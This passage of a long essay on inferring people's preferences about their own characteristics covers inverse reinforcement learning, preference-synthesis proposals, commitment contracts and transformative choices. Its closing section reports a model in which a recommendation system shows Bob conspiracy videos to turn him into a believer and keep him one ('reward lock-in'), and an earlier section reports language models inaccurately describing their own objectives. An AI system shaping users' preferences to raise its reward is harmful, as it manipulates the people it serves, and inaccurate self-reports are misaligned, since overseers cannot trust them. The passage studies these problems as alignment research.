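Ng and Russell note that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, a problem they call degeneracy. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal. They suggest choosing a reward function that maximises the difference in value between the observed policy and worse ones. This does not help determine g(χ), because adding 50 to the value of every policy leaves those differences unchanged.

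They also prefer simple reward functions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that they add a penalty that favours rewards of zero in all but a few states. This tends to push a constant like g(χ) towards zero. A value of zero means that Lena does not care whether she is musical, which is a definite claim about her and may be false, even though zero may seem a cautious default.

The method of Ramachandran and Amir shows the uncertainty. Suppose an observer starts with a wide range of possible values for g(χ). If he thinks they are unrelated to how a person likes to spend evenings, watching Lena will leave that range unchanged. Watching her will change his estimate if he assumes that people who love concerts are usually glad to be musical, but he could not have learned that connection from choices like hers.

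A more general problem is that people do not always choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is a planner that turns the reward into behaviour, with all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and for any reward function, some planner would produce that same behaviour. Lena might like concerts and be good at getting what she likes, she might hate them and reliably pick what she hates, or she might have no preferences at all and go out of habit.

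We would normally reject the last two explanations as far-fetched and choose the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue that this does not pick out the right explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program's length. The explanation on which Lena wants nothing may be shorter than the true one, because a true account has to describe her biases in detail. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to reproduce such quirks. These conclusions depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design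 one in which the true explanation was the shortest. The claim that the true explanation is complicated is a conjecture supported by examples.

If a machine acts on what it infers from Lena's behaviour, with no assumptions about her rationality, any policy it follows on her behalf might turn out very badly. Under some reward function compatible with her behaviour, the policy would lose at least half as much as the worst possible mistake.

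This problem is independent of the one about g(χ). If the observer knew that Lena was perfectly rational, he could rule out the explanation in which she hates concerts, but he still would not know whether she liked being musical. Conversely, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem can remain even when an observer has seen a person act in every possible environment, including ones where she could change what she is like.

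They set aside two more familiar kinds of ambiguity as less serious. The first is that adding a constant to a reward function makes no difference, which they call unproblematic because the order of preferences stays the same. This is correct for Lena's evenings, but not once the alternatives include being unmusical, because g(χ) then adds different amounts to different alternatives and can reverse their order. The second comes from seeing too few environments, and an observer could remove it by watching optimal behaviour in all possible ones. The gap about Lena is in principle of this second kind, but closing it would require environments in which she could stop being musical.

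Skalse and colleagues give a general way to decide when such gaps matter. They group all the reward functions that would produce the same data, then ask whether they all lead to the same answer to the question at hand. They also show that if no path leads to a state, even unlimited observations of a noisily rational agent do not constrain the reward there at all. A life in which Lena is unmusical is such a state. The observer therefore lacks more than a single constant, because Lena's choices also do not show how she would rank concerts and films within that life.

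For many purposes this does no harm. An assistant that books Lena's evenings needs to know only that she prefers concerts. Abbeel and Ng similarly note that their method for learning from an expert nearly matches the expert's performance, even though it may never recover the expert's reward function. But a doctor considering a drug that might damage Lena's ear for music needs to know how much she values being musical. Skalse and colleagues warn that when someone learns a reward function in one environment and uses it in another with very different reachable states, the result mostly reflects the built-in tendencies of the learning method. Their results also assume that the method correctly models how people choose, which they admit is unlikely to be perfectly true.

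### Adding assumptions

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation, which the two call normative assumptions. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives several examples. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that a person's moral values count for more than her tastes. Other assumptions would cover how to extend preferences to new situations, or how to correct for prejudices that someone would rather not have. Gorman and Armstrong think nobody could write out the full list by hand, and expect programmers to try some assumptions, see what the system does, and revise them.

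An assumption about fixed characteristics has to connect g(χ) to something other than Lena's choices. One possible assumption is that a sincere wish to be different counts as a preference to be different. Another is that people generally like being the way they are. These assumptions could lead to opposite conclusions about Arrow's sick man, who wishes he were well. Programmers who adopted the wrong one might not notice, because the system would still predict everyone's choices correctly. The mistake would show only when the system offered someone a change she did not want, or failed to offer one she did.

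Even this approach does not cover every preference, since Gorman and Armstrong exclude, in a footnote, those that would not affect action in any conceivable circumstance. Lena's attitude to being musical is covered, because we can easily imagine a treatment that would test it. John's preference between being Queen Victoria and being Spartacus may well be excluded, if no possible option could make him either of them.

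It is also an assumption that g(χ) has a definite value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to utility functions partly because they ignore the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. Lena may have no exact rate at which she would trade her musical ear for better evenings. If so, her choices can't reveal one, and any number an observer assigned would be invented.

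Even a correct number would not settle what anyone should do. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that we cannot work out what we ought to do just by studying what people choose or believe, because they may be mistaken. For example, if Lena dislikes being musical only because of something her parents told her, a friend might hesitate to help her become less musical.

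### Armstrong's programme

Armstrong later proposed a way to infer people's preferences from more than their behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his programme as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which an AI does most of the inferring, but people must build in the right assumptions.

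Armstrong's main assumption is about where preferences are. He looks for them in people's mental models, and starts with what he calls partial preferences. In a partial preference, someone compares two situations that differ in one respect and are otherwise alike, as when she wishes she were rich instead of poor. Each has a weight that reflects how strongly she holds it. The programme then has three stages:

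1. Find the partial preferences, partly by asking short hypothetical questions that disturb the person's way of thinking as little as possible.
2. Extend each one to situations she has not considered, using similar preferences as a guide.
3. Combine them into a single utility function, giving more influence to those with greater weight.

Hugo's wish to be musical fits this scheme easily, because he can compare himself with and without an ear for music even if there is no course. Armstrong also puts preferences about oneself in a separate category, which he calls identity preferences. An example is wanting to understand black holes oneself, rather than wanting somebody to understand them. He thinks identity preferences may be more fragile than others and may need to be combined differently. He suggests using something close to the lowest value, so that a gain in one respect cannot easily make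 up for losing another part of who one is. Suppose someone's wishes to be honest and to be curious are both satisfied to degree 5. If the degrees change to 9 and 1, the sum is still 10, but the lowest value falls from 5 to 1.

Preferences about preferences can also affect how much weight a person's other wishes get. If Hugo wants to be more generous, his generous wishes count for more and his selfish ones for less. Jeffrey's smoker wishes he preferred abstaining, and that wish could count in the same way even while he goes on smoking.

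The derivation about g(χ) does not apply to the programme, because the programme's evidence is not limited to choices among options with the same χ. But the programme has to assume that people make fairly definite mental comparisons of this kind, and that someone can identify them and measure their weights on one scale. Armstrong acknowledges that calling these comparisons preferences is a decision that observation does not require. He also worries that asking about a preference can create it, which is one reason to keep the questions short.

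Extending the comparisons is harder for characteristics than for many other things. When Hugo says he would like to be braver, he probably has a few situations in mind, such as speaking up at work, and what he would want in a war is not obvious. Armstrong proposes giving less weight to preferences about extreme situations, because the concepts people use may no longer apply there. The programme would therefore be more informative about Hugo's wish for a musical ear than about a wish to be someone else entirely.

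### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts by observing that people care about far more than they ever have occasion to show. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom. He inferred this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health, rather than from how the cousin behaves around scorpions.

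He thinks machines could do the same if they represented why people value things. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. A standard method might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. A better one would infer that she wants to avoid the flu and believes the vaccine helps, and could then predict her attitude to other ways of avoiding it. An ordinary utility function cannot express this, because it records how much Miriam values each thing but not whether she values one for the sake of another.

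He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ_i Impact(o, x_i).

Here r(o) is what o is worth for its own sake, and Impact(o, x_i) is how much o changes the expected value of some further outcome x_i. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes that the vaccine lowers her risk from 0.4 to 0.1. Her expected value is −4 without the vaccine and −1 with it. The impact is 3, so if she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, V(vaccinated) is 3.

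The method can tell us something about fixed characteristics. A sick man takes painkillers, pays for taxis when he is too tired to walk, and turns down invitations he would like to accept. An observer could use these choices to estimate how much he dislikes pain and tiredness, and infer that he would rather be well, although no cure exists. In effect, the observer has moved part of g(χ) into consequences that the man can choose separately. This inference assumes that the man minds pain from his illness about as much as other pain, and that the observer knows how the man believes his illness affects his life.

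The observer still doesn't know r(o), the value of the characteristic for its own sake. Suppose Hugo values close friendships at 10 and a life without them at 0, and believes that being musical would raise his chance of having them from 0.3 to 0.6. The impact is again 3. If being musical is worth 2 to him for its own sake, its total value is 5, and if it is worth −8, the total is −5. Everything the observer learned about friendship is compatible with both totals.

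De Font-Reaulx quotes a passage in which David Hume asks a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason why he hates pain. An observer can infer one value from another only as long as there is a further reason to find. There are many reasons to want health, so an observer can infer a lot about this man's values. But if someone wants to be musical even if it would bring him no friends and no more enjoyable evenings, he has no further reason from which an observer could infer that preference.

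## What other evidence can show

To find out whether Hugo wants to be musical for its own sake, an observer can look for unusual choices that change a characteristic, or ask him what he would choose if he could. How Hugo spends his evenings and what else he values don't show whether he has this preference.

### Paying to stop smoking

Jeffrey's smoker wishes he preferred abstaining. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a contract that let smokers act on a similar wish. A bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao offered them a savings account that paid no interest. A smoker opened it with at least 50 pesos (about one US dollar) and could add money but not withdraw any. Six months later, the bank tested the smoker's urine for traces of nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity.

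The bank's marketers approached 2,000 adult smokers and offered the account to 781 of them, chosen at random. Of these, 83 signed, or 11%. By the end they had deposited an average of about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income. After a year, the bank tested everyone it could find, at short notice and with no deposits at stake. Smokers who had been offered the account were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those who had been offered nothing. Among those offered nothing, between 8.9% and 14.7% had stopped smoking, depending on what one assumes about the people who took no test.

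A smoker who was sure she would act as she now wants would have little reason to lock up her money without interest. If she signs, she probably expects to want cigarettes later and would prefer not to give in. This inference assumes she signed because of the penalty, but people had other reasons to sign or refuse. When a collector came each week for the deposits, 11.9% of smokers accepted the offer, but only 4.3% did when they had to go to a branch. The collector may have saved them a trip, or they may have wanted someone to check on them.

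Refusals are harder to learn from. Nearly three quarters of the smokers offered the account had said they wanted to stop some day, but only about one in eight of these signed. Some of the others may have refused because they expected to fail and lose their money. Among those who signed, 74% had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who refused. Even so, about two thirds of the accounts ended in failure. Giné and colleagues suggest that these smokers may have been overconfident, or may have known the risk and used the contract to make a serious attempt.

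The contract also penalises smoking, not the desire to smoke. Someone who minds only the cost of cigarettes might sign it and be indifferent to the craving. Signing is therefore better evidence of what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, a wish about which desire to act on, than of a wish to be rid of the craving. To find out whether she also wants to lose the craving, an observer could offer her a drug that removes it but leaves her free to smoke.

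### Taking things off the menu

People can also remove an option altogether, for example by asking a host not to serve wine. Economists call a set of options a menu, and have built models in which someone's choice of menu shows how she feels about choosing from it. In a well-known model by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, the value of a menu M is

U(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over the items on M. Here u is how much she values an item apart from temptation, and v is how tempting it is. Suppose water has u = 3 and v = 0, and wine has u = 1 and v = 1. A menu with only water is worth 3. If wine is added, she still drinks water, because 3 + 0 is more than 1 + 1, but the menu is now worth 3 − 1 = 2. She would therefore rather have no wine in the house, although she wouldn't drink it.

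Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, points out that the same formula covers guilt. In this reading, u is how much someone enjoys a drink and v is how highly she thinks she ought to rank it. Wine now has u = 3 and v = 0, and water has u = 1 and v = 1. A menu with only wine is worth 3. Adding water lowers this to 2 because she still drinks the wine but feels bad about passing over the water, so she would remove the water.

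Both women remove a drink they would not have chosen. One removes wine because she is ashamed of wanting it, and the other removes water because she would be ashamed to refuse it. An observer can tell their motives apart only if he already knows something about wine and water, or about the women. If he assumed that people always remove temptations, he would wrongly conclude that the second woman wishes she wanted water less.

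Ji's own model predicts something that neither temptation nor guilt explains. A man divides money between himself and a stranger. He expects himself to care about his own share, u, but thinks he ought to care about the stranger's share, v. Ji measures how good it is to choose x from a menu by how far x exceeds a reference level:

V(x, M) = v(x) − [max (u + v) − max u],

where both maxima are over the menu. Suppose he can choose a fair split (5, 5) or a selfish split (6, 4), with his own share written first. The reference level is 10 − 6 = 4, so choosing the fair split is worth 5 − 4 = 1. Now add a third option, (7, 7). The reference level rises to 14 − 7 = 7, and choosing the new option is worth 7 − 7 = 0. Both people get more money, but he can no longer be proud of his choice, since anyone would have made it.

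If he cares enough about this pride, he will remove (7, 7) beforehand and take the fair split. Neither a wish for money nor a wish to avoid temptation can explain this, because (7, 7) is best for everyone. Removing it would therefore be good evidence that he cares about what his choice expresses. Ji's paper is theoretical, so it does not show whether people would do this.

Even a successful experiment would not show which desires people want to have. Ji separates this from "preferring a preference", which Ji uses to mean preferring to behave as if one had that preference. In one of Ji's examples, a woman may be upset because her husband chose not to wash the dishes, or because she knows he dislikes washing them even when he does it willingly. Similarly, the man dividing money may want to be someone who picks the fair split, and not mind that he is still drawn to the selfish one.

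Ji also proposes a test that doesn't use menus. A participant sees how several strangers behaved in earlier games and picks one of them to decide how to split money with her. If the stranger will choose between a fair and a selfish split, she should favour someone who chose fairness when selfishness was possible over someone who had no choice. Her pick shows which preferences she wants the stranger to have. But she wants the stranger to have them because they will bring her money, and she may not want them for herself.

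### Norma and the undivided prize

Ji concedes that, in the experiment on menus, removing (7, 7) still means turning it down, so a man who removes it may feel responsible for leaving the stranger with less. To avoid this, he might keep it on the menu even though he would have been happier if someone else had removed it.

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, call this the non-comparability problem. They illustrate it with Norma, who has to divide a sum of money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally, because she would hate to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, but she secretly wishes someone would take the decision away from her and give her everything. If she is allowed to hand the decision to someone who will do that, she still splits the money herself, because she would also be responsible for the outcome if she delegated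 the decision.

Norma's choices can't reveal her wish for the same reason that Lena's can't reveal how much she values being musical. The term that cancels is now W(X), the value of facing the set of options X, which is the same whatever Norma picks from it. Offering Norma a choice between menus only creates a larger set of options that she is again responsible for. Bernheim and colleagues prove that in a general model of this kind, adding further layers of choice never reveals how she ranks outcomes that somebody else assigns. An economist can get an answer by assuming that her feelings depend only on the last layer, but can't use her choices to test that assumption.

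People can want a characteristic that they can't acquire by deliberate effort. For example, nobody can become spontaneous by following a schedule. Similarly, a shy man may turn down a course in public speaking because he would feel like a fraud, but still wish he had been born confident.

Bernheim and colleagues propose combining choices with reports of feelings. They tested this in 2021 in an online experiment that 2,800 people completed. In some rounds, a participant chose between two divisions of money with a partner, such as $2 each or $4 for herself and nothing for the partner. In others, a computer imposed one of these divisions, and if that round counted, the partner was told that the participant was not responsible. Participants rated how far each outcome led them to feel guilt, pride, happiness and four other things, on a scale from 1 to 5. The analysis then had three steps:

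1. Estimate from participants' own choices how much weight they give to each feeling. If people give up money to avoid guilt, for example, guilt gets a negative weight.
2. Collect the same ratings for divisions imposed by the computer.
3. Apply the weights to these ratings and convert the results into dollars.

On average, participants were better off when the computer imposed a division than when they chose the same division themselves, by $1.03 for the less equal divisions and $0.37 for the more equal ones. Their choices therefore exaggerated how much they would like someone else to impose equality. Part of the difference arose because participants did not know which division the computer had rejected. When they could see it, the difference fell to $0.76 and $0.17 respectively, and the second figure was not clearly different from zero.

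This method could provide some evidence about Lena. She could rate how she feels as a musical person and how she would expect to feel without her ear for music, and researchers could estimate the weights from her choices on other matters. She would have to predict the second set of feelings, though, and the method requires the weights to be the same in both cases. The experiment gives some support for stable weights, because weights estimated from one type of decision predicted choices in another quite accurately. But both types of decision involved dividing a few dollars, and becoming unmusical might change which feelings Lena cares about.

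The method also assumes that people ultimately care only about their own mental states. Adler's Fakespeare has the same experiences as Shakespeare but writes junk, so the method would have to assign their lives equal value. For someone who wants to write great plays, the method would measure the pleasure of believing she had written them.

How a change comes about also matters outside the laboratory. In one of three surveys from March 2025, Bernheim and colleagues asked Americans about raising the penalty for withdrawing retirement savings early from 10% to 30%. Of the respondents, 44.0% said the higher penalty would make them better off if they chose it themselves, but only 19.3% said it would if the government imposed it. Similarly, the smokers who signed the bank's contract might have resented a compulsory one.

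### Would you take a pill to be kinder?

Researchers can also ask people about changes that are not yet possible. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than those they considered less fundamental, such as concentration.

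Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), a blog post about the research, lists 19 traits in order of how fundamental people considered them. Reflexes and rote memory ranked lowest, music ability was eighth from the bottom, and empathy and kindness were at the top. The most common reason people gave for refusing a drug was wanting to remain authentic.

Even if most people would refuse a pill that made them kinder, they might not be content with how kind they are. Someone might want very much to be kinder and still refuse the pill because she thinks kindness from a pill would not be hers. Her refusal would then show little about whether she would rather be kinder or stay as she is. It would help to ask her a second question that leaves out the pill, such as whether she would be pleased to learn that she had always been kinder than she thought.

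Another result supports this caution. Riis and colleagues found that people became more interested in improving fundamental traits when an advertisement described a drug as enabling their fundamental self rather than enhancing it. This wording removed their preference for improving less fundamental traits. The change in the trait was the same under both descriptions, so at least part of the reluctance to improve fundamental traits came from how people understood what the drug would do to them. Moral disapproval seems to explain less of it. How acceptable people found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it.

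People also don't have to live with their answers to hypothetical questions, and may give the ones that make them look good. For example, in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) asked 4,934 Americans to choose between imaginary situations, most of which differed in the person's own income, the average income in the country, and what other people believed the person's income to be. The person could not change these beliefs by, say, buying a better car.

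When asked directly to choose between situations, participants preferred on average to seem poorer. Other participants guessed which situation most people would pick, and earned a bonus if they were right. Their guesses implied that people would give up 0.259% of their income to seem 1% richer. Bottan and colleagues think that the direct question led people to hide a wish that sounds vain, and that people draw on their own preferences when they guess about others.

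Guessing games may work for a wish that many people share and few admit to, but they are less suited to unusual preferences. Suppose Lena would rather not be musical and thinks that most people would love to be. To earn the bonus, she has to answer that people prefer being musical. Her answer shows less about her own preference if she judges other people accurately.

### Trading years of life for health

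Health economists ask a different kind of hypothetical question, because they need to know how bad it is to have various conditions. In a time trade-off, an interviewer asks whether someone would rather live for ten years with a condition or for fewer years in full health. The interviewer then varies the number of healthy years until both options seem equally good. If this happens at eight years, the condition has a value of

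8/10 = 0.8,

on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. Arrow's sick man could answer this question although there is no cure for him to buy. His answer would also show how strongly he prefers health, whereas "I would rather be well" shows only the direction.

Dividing by ten assumes that every year of life counts the same. Suppose instead that each year counts 0.95 times as much to the man as the one before. Ten years are then worth about 8.03 of his first years, and eight years are worth about 6.73. He is still indifferent between ten years with the condition and eight without it, but the value of the condition is now 6.73/8.03, or 0.84, rather than 0.8. Some people also refuse to give up any time, perhaps because they think it wrong to bargain with their lives, and their answers make every condition look as good as full health.

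Patients often value their own condition more highly than members of the public do when asked to imagine it. Suppose patients with a certain condition would give up one year of life in ten to be well, and healthy people think they would give up three. A year with the condition is then worth 0.9 of a healthy year to the patients and 0.7 to the public.

The public may be wrong about what the condition is like. People who imagine losing the use of their legs may think about stairs and forget that most of a day is spent on meals, work and conversation. They may also picture the difficult first month, although the question is about ten years. Patients can make mistakes too, since someone who has been ill from childhood has to imagine full health.

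Or both groups may be describing the condition correctly at different times. A runner who can no longer run may take up chess and come to enjoy it as much, so her life improves by standards she has always had. She may instead stop caring about sport, and then she would give a higher answer because her standards had changed, partly as a result of the illness. Economists often call both changes adaptation, but she has found another way to get what she originally wanted only in the first case.

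The gap could also be a difference in values. A healthy woman might know exactly how the former runner lives, and that she is content, but still prefer a life with running in it. She would be like Broome's academic, who can understand why the financial adviser likes her life without wanting it himself.

Researchers can partly separate these explanations by showing healthy people how patients actually spend their days. If the gap closes, the public was probably misinformed. If it remains, a difference in values becomes more likely. Researchers can also ask people who have recovered, since they know what the condition was like. If they answer as current patients do, this suggests that healthy people underestimate life with the condition. If they answer like the public, the result is harder to interpret, because they may have forgotten how well they coped, or their preferences may have changed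 back when their health returned.

If the figures differ because the two groups have different values, neither 0.9 nor 0.7 is a mistake. The patients' figure measures how much people with the condition want to be rid of it, and the public's figure measures how much healthy people want to avoid it. Neither figure shows who is better off, because the scale sets full health at 1 for everyone, which needs the same defence as the structuralists' common scales.

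### Comparing what language models say with what they choose

A patient can say how she weighs health against years of life, but researchers can seldom watch her make that trade. They can more easily compare statements with choices in language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they can give a model many similar cases. Yamin, Tang and colleagues made this comparison for decisions in four areas of medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*

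For each case, they asked the model how probable it considered the possible conditions and what it would decide. They then looked for the weighting of different mistakes that would best explain the decisions, as an observer could with the emergency doctor's threshold for treatment. The calculation assumes that the model's decisions depend on the probabilities it states.

Yamin and colleagues used the estimated costs to check whether a model's decisions were consistent, whether it could correctly describe the objectives behind them, and whether a user could change them by specifying other costs. Many models were fairly consistent, but they had significant weaknesses in describing their own objectives and in adopting those users gave them. A language model's account of what it prefers is therefore weak evidence unless its choices support it. But the choices in this study concern patients. If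 a model also valued one of its own features, that value would be the same whichever diagnosis it gave, and would cancel out as Lena's did.

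## When the characteristics can be changed

Suppose a doctor offers Lena a drug that would cure her migraines but permanently destroy her ear for music. The cure is worth 3 to her, and her evenings would be worth 1 less, so the drug leaves her 2 better off if we ignore g(χ), the value she puts on being musical in itself. If being musical is worth 5 more to her than being unmusical, the drug leaves her 3 worse off, and if it is worth 5 less, the drug leaves her 7 better off. What she does on her evenings out is consistent with either value, but g(χ) no longer cancels when we compare the two options, because she keeps her ear for music under only one of them.

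The drug would not change Lena's opinion of being musical, so she can judge its effect by one set of preferences. Other changes also alter the preferences a person would use to judge them.

### An earlier glass of whisky

Yaari's model of addiction is a small case of this kind. Broome works through a version with two periods. In the first, a woman drinks w₁ units of whisky. In the second, she has w₂ units of whisky and b₂ units of bread, and the more she drank earlier, the more bread she will give up for another drink. We can represent her preferences in the second period by

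U(w₂, b₂; w₁) = w₁w₂ + b₂.

If she drank 1 unit earlier, she will now give up one unit of bread for one of whisky, and if she drank 2, she will give up two. Dividing by w₁ does not affect these exchange rates, so

V(w₂, b₂; w₁) = w₂ + b₂/w₁

represents the same preferences, and the same effect of earlier drinking on them. Suppose she has 2 units of whisky and 4 of bread in the second period.

| Earlier whisky (w₁) | Bread she would give up for a unit of whisky | U | V |
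|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Dividing by w₂ instead would be a mistake, because she does rank amounts of w₂. If she drank 1 unit earlier, U is 6 for 2 units of whisky with 4 of bread, and 5 for 1 unit of whisky with the same bread. Dividing would change these to 3 and 5, so she would seem to prefer 1 unit of whisky to 2.

Yaari assumed that one course of consumption is better for her than another if it raises her utility at some time and never lowers it. Suppose that in the first period she is indifferent between one drink and two, because to have the second she must give up some bread that she likes just as much. By Yaari's condition, the second drink was good for her if we use U and bad for her if we use V. Broome points out that the rise from 6 to 8 comes only from how we happened to write the function, so neither the 8 nor the 4 is evidence that the earlier drinking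 was good or bad for her.

In the second period this does no harm, since w₁ is in the past and both functions predict the same choices. In the first period, however, she can still decide how much to drink. An adviser trying to maximise her later utility would encourage her to drink more if he used U and less if he used V. He would be treating a cause of her preferences as one of their objects, as the merged function W did, and he could not discover the mistake from any record of what she buys. He could ask whether she wants to become someone with a stronger taste for whisky, but her answer would express a further preference, which neither function includes.

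### Deciding whether to become a parent

The drinker at least knows what whisky and bread are like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people sometimes have to decide without knowing what their options are like. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, the philosopher Pettigrew gives the example of tasting Vegemite for the first time. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what she values. Having a first child may be transformative in both ways.

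Strohmaier and Messerli reconstruct Paul's argument as follows. People normally decide by imagining themselves in each outcome and noticing how good it seems. Someone who has never been a parent can't do this reliably for parenthood, because she doesn't know what it is like or what she will care about by then. She therefore can't assign the outcome a utility, so she can't work out which option has the higher expected utility. Paul thinks surveys of parents can't solve this problem, because they are too coarse to predict how this particular woman will find parenthood, and because the decision would not be authentically hers if she relied on them instead of her own imagination.

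Dougherty and colleagues reply that a person can know how good an experience would be without knowing what it would be like. She might learn this from friends, or from similar experiences of her own. Pettigrew gives a related answer to the worry about authenticity. Suppose 70% of people in a survey value being a parent highly, and a woman concludes that there is a 70% chance that she would too. If she then learned that these people differed drastically from her in everything else they valued, she would drop the estimate. So she is using other people's answers to find out about herself, not deferring to the majority.

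Strohmaier and Messerli describe a comparison by Messerli and a colleague, who found that people mispredict their future happiness about as often for transformative experiences as for others. If so, parenthood is no harder to imagine than many things people decide about every day. But the comparison is relevant to Paul's argument only if predicting one's happiness is a good test of how well one can imagine a new life, which she could deny.

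The unknown part may also be too small to change the decision. In a model by Reuter and Messerli, someone gives each consideration a weight and scores each option on it from 0 to 1. Suppose her partner's wishes have weight 0.4 and wholly favour a child, money has weight 0.35 and favours neither side, and what parenthood would feel like has weight 0.25 and is unknown. Even if the feeling turned out as badly as possible, having a child would score

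0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.575,

and not having one would score at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425. When Reuter and Messerli asked people for their weights, the feeling usually counted for little enough that the other considerations could settle the matter. Parents gave weights similar to those of people without children, which is some evidence that becoming a parent does not change them much. Critics replied that people give little weight to whatever they find hard to evaluate, and that this does not make it unimportant.

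Paul's own solution is that someone can choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like, however it turns out. Strohmaier and Messerli object that this conflicts with her standard of authenticity, which requires people to imagine the outcomes, because people can be curious about being a parent without imagining it. Curiosity also seems too slight a reason when the possible outcomes include years of regret. Strohmaier and Messerli cite an estimate that about a fifth of parents regret having children.

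### Weighing earlier and later selves

Even if a woman could predict everything about her life as a parent, she would still have to decide which of her preferences should count. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, Anne would rather go on travelling with John than settle down with a baby, but she expects that she would come to prefer settling down if she had one.

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs thinks Anne should act on what she wants now, even if this prevents her future self from getting what she would want. This seems reasonable if Anne regards the later preference as a kind of corruption, but less so if she thinks it is a perfectly good way to feel. Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that Anne should ask which preferences she would prefer to have. Jeffrey's smoker has this kind of preference. But motherhood might change Anne's answer too, and she would then have to choose between her present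 answer and her later one.

Pettigrew proposes that all her selves should count. Anne's local utility at a time measures how much she values an outcome at that time. When she decides, she uses a weighted sum of the local utilities that she has at each moment of the life in question:

global utility = β₁lu₁ + β₂lu₂ + … + βₙluₙ,

where luᵢ is her local utility for that life at moment i, and βᵢ is the weight she gives to it. Take just two moments, before and after the decision, and suppose Anne values the two lives as follows.

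| | Anne now | Anne later, in that life |
|---|---|---|
| Having a child | 2 | 8 |
| Travelling | 6 | 6 |

If Anne gives her later self a weight of β and her present self a weight of 1 − β, having a child is worth 2(1 − β) + 8β, or 2 + 6β, and travelling is worth 6. She should therefore have a child if β is more than two thirds.

The formula doesn't determine β. Pettigrew considers giving less weight to selves whose values differ greatly from one's present values. This would allow a left-wing voter to ignore the conservative she may become. But it would also let Anne dismiss the mother she might become just because that mother would have different values, which Pettigrew thinks would be a mistake. He leaves open how the weights should be chosen.

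The weighted sum has another problem, which no choice of weights can solve. It adds the 8 from Anne's life as a mother to the 2 from her life now, and compares the result with a 6 from a life in which she never became one. This makes sense only if all three numbers are on the same scale. If we halve the numbers Anne would assign as a mother, they still rank everything the same way, but having a child is then worth 2 + 2β. That never exceeds 4, so Anne should travel whatever weights we choose. Isaacs raises this objection to an earlier part of Pettigrew's theory, which averages the utilities of different people.

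According to Strohmaier and Messerli, Pettigrew later answered that people have far more insight into their own past selves than into anyone else. A mother can remember how much she enjoyed travelling, but Anne has to make the comparison before she has a child, when she has no memories of motherhood.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Anne makes her own decision, but a recommendation system can change what its users want without anyone having decided that it should. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by giving a person several possible reward functions instead of one. Which one he has depends on his state of mind, θ, which includes his beliefs, his moods and anything else that affects how he evaluates events. The system's actions can change both the world and θ, so the same event can get different scores depending on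 which version of the person evaluates it.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theory videos. At first he hates them, and each day of watching is worth −100 to him. After one day he becomes a believer, and each day of watching is then worth +100 to him. If the system stops showing them, he becomes a sceptic again. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a day without the videos is worth 0 to Bob in either state, and that the system runs for three days.

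Before the system can maximise Bob's reward, its designers must decide which of his preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets, and four of them are enough to show why this decision is difficult. The fourth row of the table is based on the assumption that Bob would value each day of videos at −100 if he had accurate information and time to think.

| Preferences that count | Three days of videos, if Bob starts as a sceptic | Three days of videos, if Bob starts as a believer |
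|---|---|---|
| Those he has at the start | −300 | +300 |
| Those he has at the end | +300 | +300 |
| Those he has on each day | +100 | +300 |
| Those he would endorse on reflection | −300 | −300 |

Showing nothing is worth 0 throughout, so the system shows the videos wherever the figure is positive.

If the system serves Bob's initial preferences and he starts as a sceptic, it leaves him alone. But if its designers measured his preferences after he had become a believer, it would keep him a believer, and would even win him back if he stopped believing and no longer wanted to watch. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Serving initial preferences can also lead the system to change people. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it and would dislike it if he became one. A system that served his initial preferences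 would push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though each day would be worth −10 by his new preferences.

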